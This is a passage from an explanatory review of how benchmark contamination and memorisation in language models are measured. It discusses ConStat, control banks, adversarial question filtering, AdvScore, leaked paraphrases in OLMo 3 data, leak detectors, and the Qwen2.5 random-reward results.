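Dekoninck and colleagues consider the syntax-specific type the most serious and the benchmark-specific type the least. A benchmark-specific excess may have nothing to do with memorisation. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA. They suspect this happened because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required an immediate answer, and Phi-2 is a small model trained to reason.

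### Tests on contaminated models

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2 on half of each benchmark, using different settings. They could then measure the true inflation by comparing accuracy on the training half with accuracy on the other half. The table shows four of the 18 models they trained on GSM8K.

| Model and training data | Score | Measured inflation | Excess over reworded questions | Excess over new questions |
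|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original questions | 92.1% | 79.4 points | 40.4 points | 82.8 points |
| Llama-2, original questions, one pass | 25.2% | 7.9 points | 5.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Llama-2, reworded questions | 64.6% | 50.4 points | −6.8 points | 55.7 points |
| Phi-2, original questions, low learning rate | 60.1% | 6.5 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

Across all four benchmarks, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models using new questions. Using reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. The best competing method detected 71% and 85%, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on questions known to be clean. With new questions, the only GSM8K model ConStat missed was the Phi-2 model in the last row.

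The estimates from new questions also followed the measured inflation closely, with an *r*² of 0.94. But on GSM8K they were too high for 17 of the 18 models, by about 4 points on average. Fine-tuning on half of GSM8K may have taught the models something about its style that helped on the other half but not on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. ConStat would count that benefit as contamination. An error of 4 points matters little when the inflation is 79 points, but it could change the result of a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

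Every model in this test was contaminated, so the detection rates don't measure false alarms. Dekoninck and colleagues studied false alarms by simulating a clean model. When the original questions were easier than the reference questions, a plain comparison of scores often flagged the model, while ConStat remained reliable. A simpler correction, adjusting only for the average and spread of the scores, failed when the relation between scores on the two sets was curved.

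### What the reference models must have in common with the tested model

ConStat assumes that a clean model would fall on the same curve as the reference models. Fine-tuning can break this assumption by giving a model an unusual mix of skills, as the Phi-2 result shows. Reference models with similar fine-tuning but no exposure to the benchmark would be a better comparison for a fine-tuned model.

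The reference models also need to be fairly clean. If they are contaminated, ConStat measures only how much more a model's score is inflated than theirs, and will miss some cases. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their reference models against the others, they found four cases of sample-specific contamination in three models. They removed Mistral-7b-v0.1 but kept Llama-3-70b and Llama-2-Instruct-70b to avoid raising the false alarm rate. *Excess Separability* (2026), which matches questions by difficulty, acknowledges a similar circularity, since its reference models must be free of the contamination the method is meant to detect.

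Machine-written questions may also favour the model that wrote them, and Dekoninck and colleagues advise against using them to test that model. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found no such general advantage on questions about anomalies in texts. None of the four model families it compared scored highest on questions its own model had written. This is mildly reassuring, but the result might not hold for mathematics questions.

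Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the ConStat data, including answers from 47 public models. They compared each model's drop with the median drop on the same benchmark and found 3 of 188 cases where the drop was unusually large, confirmed on both reworded and new questions. The clearest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, whose drop exceeded the median by 16.4 points on reworded questions and 6.1 on new ones. Dekoninck and colleagues flagged none of these three cases. Both analyses used the same answers, so the choice of correction and threshold evidently affects which models look contaminated.

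Testing many models creates a further risk of false alarms. *MathConstruct* (2025) followed ConStat in comparing scores on its olympiad-style problems with scores on versions reworded by GPT-4o. One of the 12 models, o1-mini, dropped 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. That drop is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 12 tests.

### Corrections without reference models

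Opoku and Banahene replace reference models with a control bank, a private set of questions that no model can have seen. Each question has a first version, written to resemble the public benchmark, and later rewordings. A model's drop in accuracy between the first version and the rewordings cannot come from memory, so it is an estimate of how much accuracy that model loses from rewording alone. The method therefore does not need to assume that the extra difficulty affects the base and fine-tuned models equally.

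The control questions may still differ from the benchmark. Opoku and Banahene allow for this with a margin, ρ, the largest assumed difference between the rewording losses on the two sets. The range for the loss from memory then runs

- from: lowest benchmark drop − highest control drop − ρ
- to: highest benchmark drop − lowest control drop + ρ

Suppose a model's drop is between 6 and 14 points on the benchmark and between 1 and 5 on the control bank. If ρ is zero, the loss from memory is between 1 and 13 points. If ρ is 2, the range is −1 to 15, which includes zero. The data cannot determine ρ, so the method reports the result for several values. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on GSM8K and ARC and found no clear advantage for the published wording.

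Researchers who control the training can avoid comparing questions of different difficulty. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the information needed for a different half of 1,024 programming tasks. For each task, one copy had therefore seen the answer and the other had not. Comparing the two copies on the same task keeps difficulty constant, and both had equal amounts of fine-tuning. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points in four such comparisons. This design measures the effect of a planned leak, so it cannot show whether an existing fine-tuned model has memorised a benchmark.

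### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Some researchers make a benchmark harder by keeping only questions that a particular model, the adversary, gets wrong, so the added difficulty is partly specific to that model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) aims for this effect, searching for edits to MMLU questions that make one model fail while two others keep their accuracy.

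In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models as adversaries, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on four benchmarks. They partly fine-tuned each adversary and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions. They then removed the questions the classifiers usually got right and repeated the process until they found few more to remove.

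Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%.

The researchers also ranked models that had been fine-tuned separately, before and after the filtering. Among models that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary, all but the weakest fell several places, and none rose. These models and the adversary had apparently inherited the same weaknesses from the pretrained model.

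ANLI shows a similar pattern. Its writers targeted RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of RoBERTa-Large on other data, and it scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. The evidence is weaker here because few benchmarks of this kind exist. In a 2022 version of the study, they added a third method, which edits existing questions and is the closest of the three to a revised benchmark. They again found that model rankings could depend heavily on the adversary.

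If the base model is the adversary, the comparison with its fine-tuned version is biased in favour of fine-tuning. Suppose researchers write 1,000 candidate revisions and two equally able models answer them as follows:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 600 | 100 |
| **Base model wrong** | 100 | 200 |

Each model solves 70% of the candidates. The researchers keep only the 300 that the base model failed, so it scores 0% on the revised set and the fine-tuned model scores 33%. If both score 70% on the matching originals, the base model's accuracy drops by 70 points and the fine-tuned model's by 37. Selection alone produces this 33-point difference. Using the fine-tuned model as the adversary would produce the same bias in the opposite direction.

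Running the base model again would reduce the bias, because some of its failures were due to chance, but the questions that exploit its lasting weaknesses would remain. Reference models from other families share fewer of those weaknesses, so their accuracy drops would underestimate how much accuracy the base model and its fine-tuned version should lose. It is safer to write the revisions without checking them against the base or fine-tuned model, or to choose them using several unrelated models.

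Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger adversaries left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

### Comparing models with people

Human answers can help separate a fair but difficult question from a faulty one. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvScore, a measure that is high when skilled people can answer questions that skilled models cannot.

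They start from a standard model in educational testing:

probability of a right answer = σ(*d* × (skill − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A person or model whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Fitting this formula to many answers estimates the skill of each person and model and the difficulty of each question.

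For each question, the margin is the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly minus the same probability for a typical above-average model. The score adjusts this margin:

AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + informativeness)

Disagreement measures how much the chance of answering correctly varies among human experts, and a high value may point to an ambiguous question. "What is a capital of Georgia?", for example, has different answers for the country and the US state. Informativeness is higher for questions that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

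| Dataset | Type of question | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written to fool models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia written to fool models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | True or false claims | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle have negative scores because the models did better than the people, although both datasets were meant to be adversarial. Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores as they added newer models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but fell sharply, while AdvQA's fell least. These declines don't explain why the models improved, and Sung and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have trained on similar questions.

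Researchers could calculate the margin separately for the original and revised benchmarks. If people and models both do worse on the revision, it is probably harder in general. If only the models do worse, they may have memorised the original, or they may have a weakness that people do not share, such as the trouble that models had with "5 dollars" in *Fragile Reasoning*. Opoku and Banahene similarly argue that human ratings of difficulty cannot set a limit on how much accuracy a particular model might lose.

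Human testing therefore cannot show how far an uncontaminated model's score should fall. It also takes a lot of work. AdvQA required expert writers, editors and teams of trivia players, and ended up with 182 questions.

### Checking whether an edit is neutral

An easier check is to apply an edit that should not matter and see whether many models' scores shift in the same direction. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) put a sentence on the same general topic before each question. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

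The researchers ran the check on MMLU's high school statistics questions with 26 models. Each model answered every question 30 times in its original form and 30 times with added sentences, and the researchers subtracted the number of right answers on the original from the number with the added sentences. A sentence that gave away the answer would tend to make this difference positive, and a misleading one would make it negative. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models.

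Wu and colleagues say this does not prove that every added sentence is neutral. Some questions may have become easier and others harder, so that the changes cancelled out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording questions changes results in both directions, and that models often solve a paraphrase after failing the original. The neutrality check also covered only one of the study's six benchmarks, and sentences added to programming tasks or factual questions might have a different effect.

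In a test of memorisation, a change in accuracy near zero is easier to interpret than a general fall. If all 26 models had lost accuracy, the added sentences might have made the questions harder, or the models might have memorised the original questions and failed to recognise the revised ones. Repeating the check on newly written statistics questions would distinguish these explanations, because a fall in accuracy on new questions could not come from memorised answers.

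## When benchmark questions leak into training data

The size of an accuracy drop depends on when and in what form benchmark questions entered the training data. A leak can make it look as if a fine-tuned model either has memorised the benchmark or is robust.

### Four ways a leak can change the scores

Suppose a base model solves 50% of a benchmark by skill, and fine-tuning raises that to 60%. The revised questions are exactly as hard as the originals, so without a leak neither model loses accuracy. If a set leaks, the model memorises the answers to a random 40% of it. This raises accuracy on the leaked set by 20 points for the base model (40% of the 50% it cannot solve) and 16 points for the fine-tuned model (40% of the 40% it cannot solve).

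| Situation | Base model, original → revised | Fine-tuned model, original → revised | Difference of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 50% → 50% | 60% → 60% | 0 points |
| Originals in the base model's pretraining data | 70% → 50% | 76% → 60% | 4 points |
| Originals only in the fine-tuning data | 50% → 50% | 76% → 60% | −16 points |
| Close variants of both versions in the fine-tuning data | 50% → 50% | 76% → 76% | 0 points |
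| One model wrote both the fine-tuning data and the revisions | 50% → 40% | 60% → 60% | 10 points |

When the original questions are in the pretraining data, both models have memorised the same answers. The leak enlarges the base model's drop more, because there are more questions it can only answer from memory. The fine-tuned model then looks more robust, although it has memorised just as much. If fine-tuning also made it forget half the answers, its drop would shrink to 8 points and the difference between the two models' drops would grow to 12 points.

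Fine-tuning erases some memorised text, but most of it can survive. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the passages that Meditron-7B could recite from the clinical guidelines it was trained on, before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. The paper's figures imply that the model kept between 71% and 93% of the 50-token passages, depending on prompt length.

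The test works as intended when the original questions appear only in the fine-tuning data. In that case, the base model's accuracy does not drop on the revised questions, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy drops substantially.

If the fine-tuning data also contains close variants of the revised questions, the fine-tuned model can recall answers to both versions. Its accuracy drop then shrinks from 16 points to zero, even though it has memorised as many originals as before. If it had memorised only the revised versions and did not recognise the originals, it would score 60% on the originals and 76% on the revisions.

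The last row involves no leaked questions. Suppose GPT-4o writes the fine-tuning data and also rewords the benchmark. Its phrasing lowers the base model's score by 10 points, but the fine-tuned model has already been trained on similar phrasing. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Researchers could estimate it by having a person or an unrelated model write a second set of revisions and checking whether the fine-tuned model keeps its advantage.

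### Reworded benchmark questions in OLMo 3's training data

Variants of benchmark questions can enter training data without anyone copying a benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of OLMo 3 for semantic duplicates. These are items that differ in wording from a benchmark question but contain enough information to solve it. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to flatten a nested list, and the training data included a function that does this by a different method.

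The search had three steps:

1. Convert the benchmark questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The text included a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages.
2. For each question, select 100 close matches from each of five training datasets.
3. Have one Gemini model judge whether each match is a semantic duplicate, and a stronger one recheck those it accepts.

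The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers usually filter out benchmark questions by searching for long runs of identical text. No single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

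In a manual check of 190 pairs, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Each question has 500 candidates, so this error rate could produce about 27 false duplicates per question, and the results therefore depend heavily on the second check. That check must have removed most of the errors for CodeForces, since a quarter of its problems ended up with no duplicates. The first model also missed up to 30% of one type of real duplicate.

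The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems, because tasks such as flattening a list are routine and any large collection of code will contain examples of them. A model that learns from these examples is partly just learning to program. There was a clearer failure with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. At least 49.5% of its test questions appeared word for word in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed.

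### What training on duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on the original questions from both halves. MuSR, one of the benchmarks, consists of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries.

| Training data | Gain on questions with a duplicate | Gain on the other half |
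|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| MuSR, reworded | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| MBPP, reworded | 9 points | 7 points |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |

Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates gave no such gain, so a shared topic was not enough. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help either.

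Reworded copies of some benchmark questions in the training data also raised accuracy on questions that had no copy. They could raise accuracy on a revised benchmark in the same way and keep the fine-tuned model's accuracy drop small. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they mostly did not extend to related benchmarks.

The evidence that the learning is shallow is mixed. The comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that OLMo 3 scored 28% on it before training, close to the 24% expected from guessing. The comparison benchmark for ZebraLogic contained science questions instead of logic puzzles. On HumanEval, the comparison benchmark for MBPP, accuracy rose from 55% to 67% after training on the reworded tasks, so the model seems to have learned some programming skills that carried over.

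The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a given benchmark question, and mixed reworded MuSR puzzles into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. Accuracy on MuSR questions without a duplicate rose by 10 to 11 points in OLMo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. But the rate applies to each question separately, so duplicates of 125 questions made up 5% of the data. Few real datasets would contain so many duplicates from one small benchmark, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions.

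### Whether updating a benchmark removes the advantage

A revision can detect a leak only if the contaminated model loses its advantage on the revised questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this for twenty ways of updating benchmarks. They fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks and compared each model before and after contamination, using two measures:

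- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the updated version.
- **Resistance** is the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result.

Suppose a clean model solves questions 1, 2 and 4 of a five-question benchmark, but only 1 and 4 of the updated version. Its results are the same on four of the five questions, so fidelity is 0.8. If the contaminated model solves updated questions 1 to 4, its results match the clean model's on updated questions 1, 4 and 5, so resistance is 0.6.

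The table shows averages for MMLU after heavy contamination, meaning three passes through the benchmark with no other data.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Combine six changes to the question and options | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write a new question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 |

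Light rewording barely reduced the contaminated models' advantage. Replacing the questions with new ones removed most of it, but also changed the clean models' results on about a third of the questions. Writing new questions significantly improved resistance to contamination on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, while no method that kept a question's meaning did so on every benchmark.

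Large changes to a question can also make its original answer wrong. For example, a method that combined several changes turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which had a different answer.

Sun and colleagues criticise judging a benchmark update by how far a contaminated model's accuracy falls. Without a clean model's score, nobody can tell how large the fall should be. In a test of fine-tuning, the base model can provide that score only if it is clean.

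A high fidelity score may not mean that an update is good. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, translation into Chinese had near-ideal scores of about 0.96 for both fidelity and resistance, but almost every update had high fidelity on this benchmark. The clean models probably failed most of the questions in any wording, so their results would match before and after an update.

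On GSM8K, resistance stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 for every update, so contamination changed about a quarter of the results even when the text was translated. Fine-tuning on the benchmark may have changed the models' general approach to mathematics as well as causing them to memorise answers.

### Detecting leaked variants

Many methods for detecting leaks check whether a benchmark's text is unusually predictable to a model. That signal is weaker if the model has seen only a reworded version. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at how much a model's answers vary.

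They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The rewrites changed names, settings, numbers or the order of the text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on these variants, then tested each original question as follows:

1. Generate 50 answers with random sampling.
2. In each answer, find the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Add the logarithms of those probabilities and divide by the length of the answer.
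3. Calculate the variance of the 50 scores. A high variance suggests a leak.

The reasoning is that a model that has memorised a solution sometimes reproduces it and sometimes generates a new one, so its scores fall into two groups. If half the scores average −1 and half average −3, with a variance of 0.1 within each group, the overall variance is 1.1. A model that always generates a new solution would have a variance of only about 0.1.

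In the main tests on Qwen2.5 models, DVD's AUC was between 67% and 77%, so a leaked question usually received a higher score than a clean one. Most older methods did little better than chance. Min-K%++, the strongest of them on Omni-MATH, beat DVD in one of the 16 comparisons (68.1% against 66.7%) but did worse than chance on SuperGPQA.

An AUC of 77% is too low to say with confidence whether a particular question leaked. The AUC also depends on the method's settings, ranging from about 58% to 75% when Liang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 5 to 35. They also note that questions with several valid answers naturally produce more variation, which could look like a leak.

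These results cast some doubt on whether the models used to test benchmark updates were clean. Sun and colleagues used three checks to choose those models, including Min-K%, which had an AUC of at most 58% on leaked variants. Some of the models may therefore have been trained on reworded questions before the experiment began.

### Asking a model to complete a question

A more direct way to check for memorisation is to give a model the start of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). For instance, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", from a problem about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The model completed the problem exactly and gave the right answer, 7.

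The table shows how often two models reproduced the missing text exactly. LiveMathBench here is a version released in May 2025, after the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 40% | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
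| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill alone cannot explain this, because the missing text often includes what the problem asks for. On LiveMathBench, Qwen correctly answered only 2% of the truncated problems.

In *VAR-MATH*, the base model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost more accuracy on AMC problems with new numbers than the models trained by reinforcement learning did. The base model's larger drop may partly come from answers it memorised in pretraining, so this difference is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the other models robust.

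A model's failure to complete a benchmark question is weaker evidence against leakage than a successful completion is for it. A model trained on a paraphrase may know the answer without being able to reproduce the published wording.

### Regenerating the answer options

To check whether a model has memorised multiple-choice questions, researchers can hide answer options and ask the model to reproduce them. Li and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on medical exam questions. On MedQA, Med-Llama-3-8B reproduced 15.0% of the hidden options exactly, compared with 6.5% for Llama 3. A search for 30 consecutive tokens of matching text found rates of only 4.2% for Med-Llama-3-8B and 3.1% for Llama 3, missing most of the memorisation because it detects only long copied passages.

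The check needs a baseline, because some options are easy to guess and the base model may have already seen the benchmark. gpt-oss-20B reproduced 14.2% of the MedQA options before fine-tuning and 18.8% after, so fine-tuning added only 4.6 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tracked memorisation while training Med-Llama-3 to diagnose patients from hospital records. Its tendency to recite records increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. By the tenth pass, recitation had risen from 7.5% to 11.6% and accuracy had fallen.

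### Lower accuracy on memorised MMLU questions

In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three models MMLU questions without the answer options and counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced all the options exactly. Each model had memorised between 909 and 982 of 14,006 questions. On average, accuracy was 47% lower on the memorised questions than on the rest. The researchers conclude that rote memorisation can interfere with real learning.

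A simpler explanation may be that the models copied the answer options from the prompt. MMLU's section on moral scenarios has roughly 900 questions, all with the same four options, and the prompt included five example questions from the same subject. Xu and colleagues say they removed questions with repeated options, but their 14,006 questions are almost the whole benchmark, so the moral scenarios questions probably remained. They would then account for most of the supposedly memorised group, and the result would mainly show that the models were bad at moral scenarios.

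The paper also reports a strong negative correlation between memorisation and ability, but its method would produce one even if the two measures were unrelated. Xu and colleagues sorted questions into a five-by-five grid by the two measures, then calculated the correlation using only questions from two opposite corners, one with high memorisation and low ability and the other with the reverse.

A better test would compare questions of similar difficulty and use a check that a model cannot pass by copying from the prompt. The riddle experiments described earlier came closer to this because they paired each altered riddle with a genuine one.

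### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

The leak in Qwen2.5 helps explain why, in earlier reinforcement learning experiments, Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when their rewards had nothing to do with getting the right answer. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, and when the reward went to a common wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

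The researchers considered two explanations. Training might have helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings out its ability. If ability were the cause, random rewards should also help on problems that were not in Qwen's training data.

To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, and called the resulting set RandomCalculation. Many of the answers are long decimals that a model would rarely match exactly, so correct training used a reward that allowed for near misses:

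reward = 1 − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*| ÷ |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct answer. A tiny constant added to |*b*| prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 would score about 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen on 700 problems at each of two lengths, 5 and 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others. With rewards for accurate answers, Qwen improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains at most. Giving the highest rewards to the worst answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

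Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The result weakens the argument that ability explains the gains, but the two tests also differ in subject matter. MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other subjects, while RandomCalculation tests only arithmetic, so random rewards might bring out a skill that helps with one and not the other.

Adding Qwen's official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, considerably lowered the base model's starting accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without the template.

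### How a random reward could strengthen memory

Random rewards favour no particular answer, but the training method, GRPO, can still favour tokens that already have a high probability. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its previous value.

For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%. Random updates can push the probability towards either limit, and the method pushes back equally at both. For a token with a probability of 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. A probability can never exceed 100%, so the method only pushes back when the token becomes too unlikely. Overall, this makes the token more probable.

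Models tend to assign high probabilities to the tokens in memorised answers, so random rewards could reinforce those answers. In the 10-step arithmetic problems, probabilities were typically about 50%, so random rewards would do little overall to raise or lower them. But a model can also be very confident about an answer it has worked out, so this mechanism does not distinguish memory from skill.

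### Tracing the gains inside Qwen2.5

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. Llama did not show this pattern.

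The researchers traced part of the effect to layers 18 to 20 of the model. When they restored some of the weights in these layers to their values before training, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions the model had solved all along barely changed.

Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model failed it before training and solved it afterwards. A model might also meet that definition by learning the answer format or by getting lucky the second time. The base model scored 78% on the leaked questions in the layer test, so it could already solve many of them.

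They also built a detector that weakens the suspected memory mechanism only when a question appears to trigger it. It activated on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and on none of the 100 from LiveMathBench. The intervention made the model fail 19 of the 128, so the mechanism was necessary for about 15% of these gains. Memory stored elsewhere, better formatting or real skill could explain the rest.

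If reinforcement learning does help a model retrieve answers it has already memorised, it can enlarge the model's accuracy drop without adding new memorisation. The base model in the earlier example solves 50% of questions by skill and has memorised the answers to 40% of the originals. If it can retrieve only half of those answers, it scores 60% on the originals and 50% on the revisions. Training that lets it retrieve the other half without improving its skill raises only the original score, to 70%. The drop doubles from 10 to 20 points, even if the fine-tuning data contained no benchmark questions.

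### Fresh questions as a control

A fresh set consists of new questions of the same kind, written after both models finished training. GSM1k, for example, contains new school mathematics problems designed to resemble GSM8K. If a fresh set were as hard as the original questions and not written by the model that produced the fine-tuning data, the base model would score 50% on it and the fine-tuned model 60% in each situation in this section's first table. The difference is the real gain of 10 points, wherever the leak occurred.

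Comparing revised questions with their originals is more precise than comparing a benchmark with unrelated fresh questions, which may be harder or easier by chance. In the running example, 200 pairs gave a 95% confidence interval of −5 to 15 points for the difference of drops. With 200 original and 200 unrelated fresh questions, the interval would be about −7 to 17. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 37% more questions in each set.

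Fresh questions may be harder or easier overall than the originals. A model may score lower on LiveMathBench than on MATH-500 just because the LiveMathBench problems are harder. Reference models can help correct for this, as in ConStat. If the aim is only to find out whether fine-tuning improved accuracy on new questions, comparing the base and fine-tuned models on the fresh set alone avoids the problem.

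Accuracy on a fresh set of questions can still overstate how widely a skill applies. Training on reworded MuSR puzzles improved accuracy on other MuSR puzzles by about 20 points, and much of that gain might also appear on a fresh set in the same style. Testing whether the model reasons better in general requires a different benchmark that measures the same ability.

New questions can leak once people publish them or send them to a company's model for testing. Programs that generate new questions for each test, such as those behind RandomCalculation and the Knights and Knaves puzzles, avoid this problem. They work best for subjects with simple rules, so they cannot easily replace benchmarks in medicine or law.
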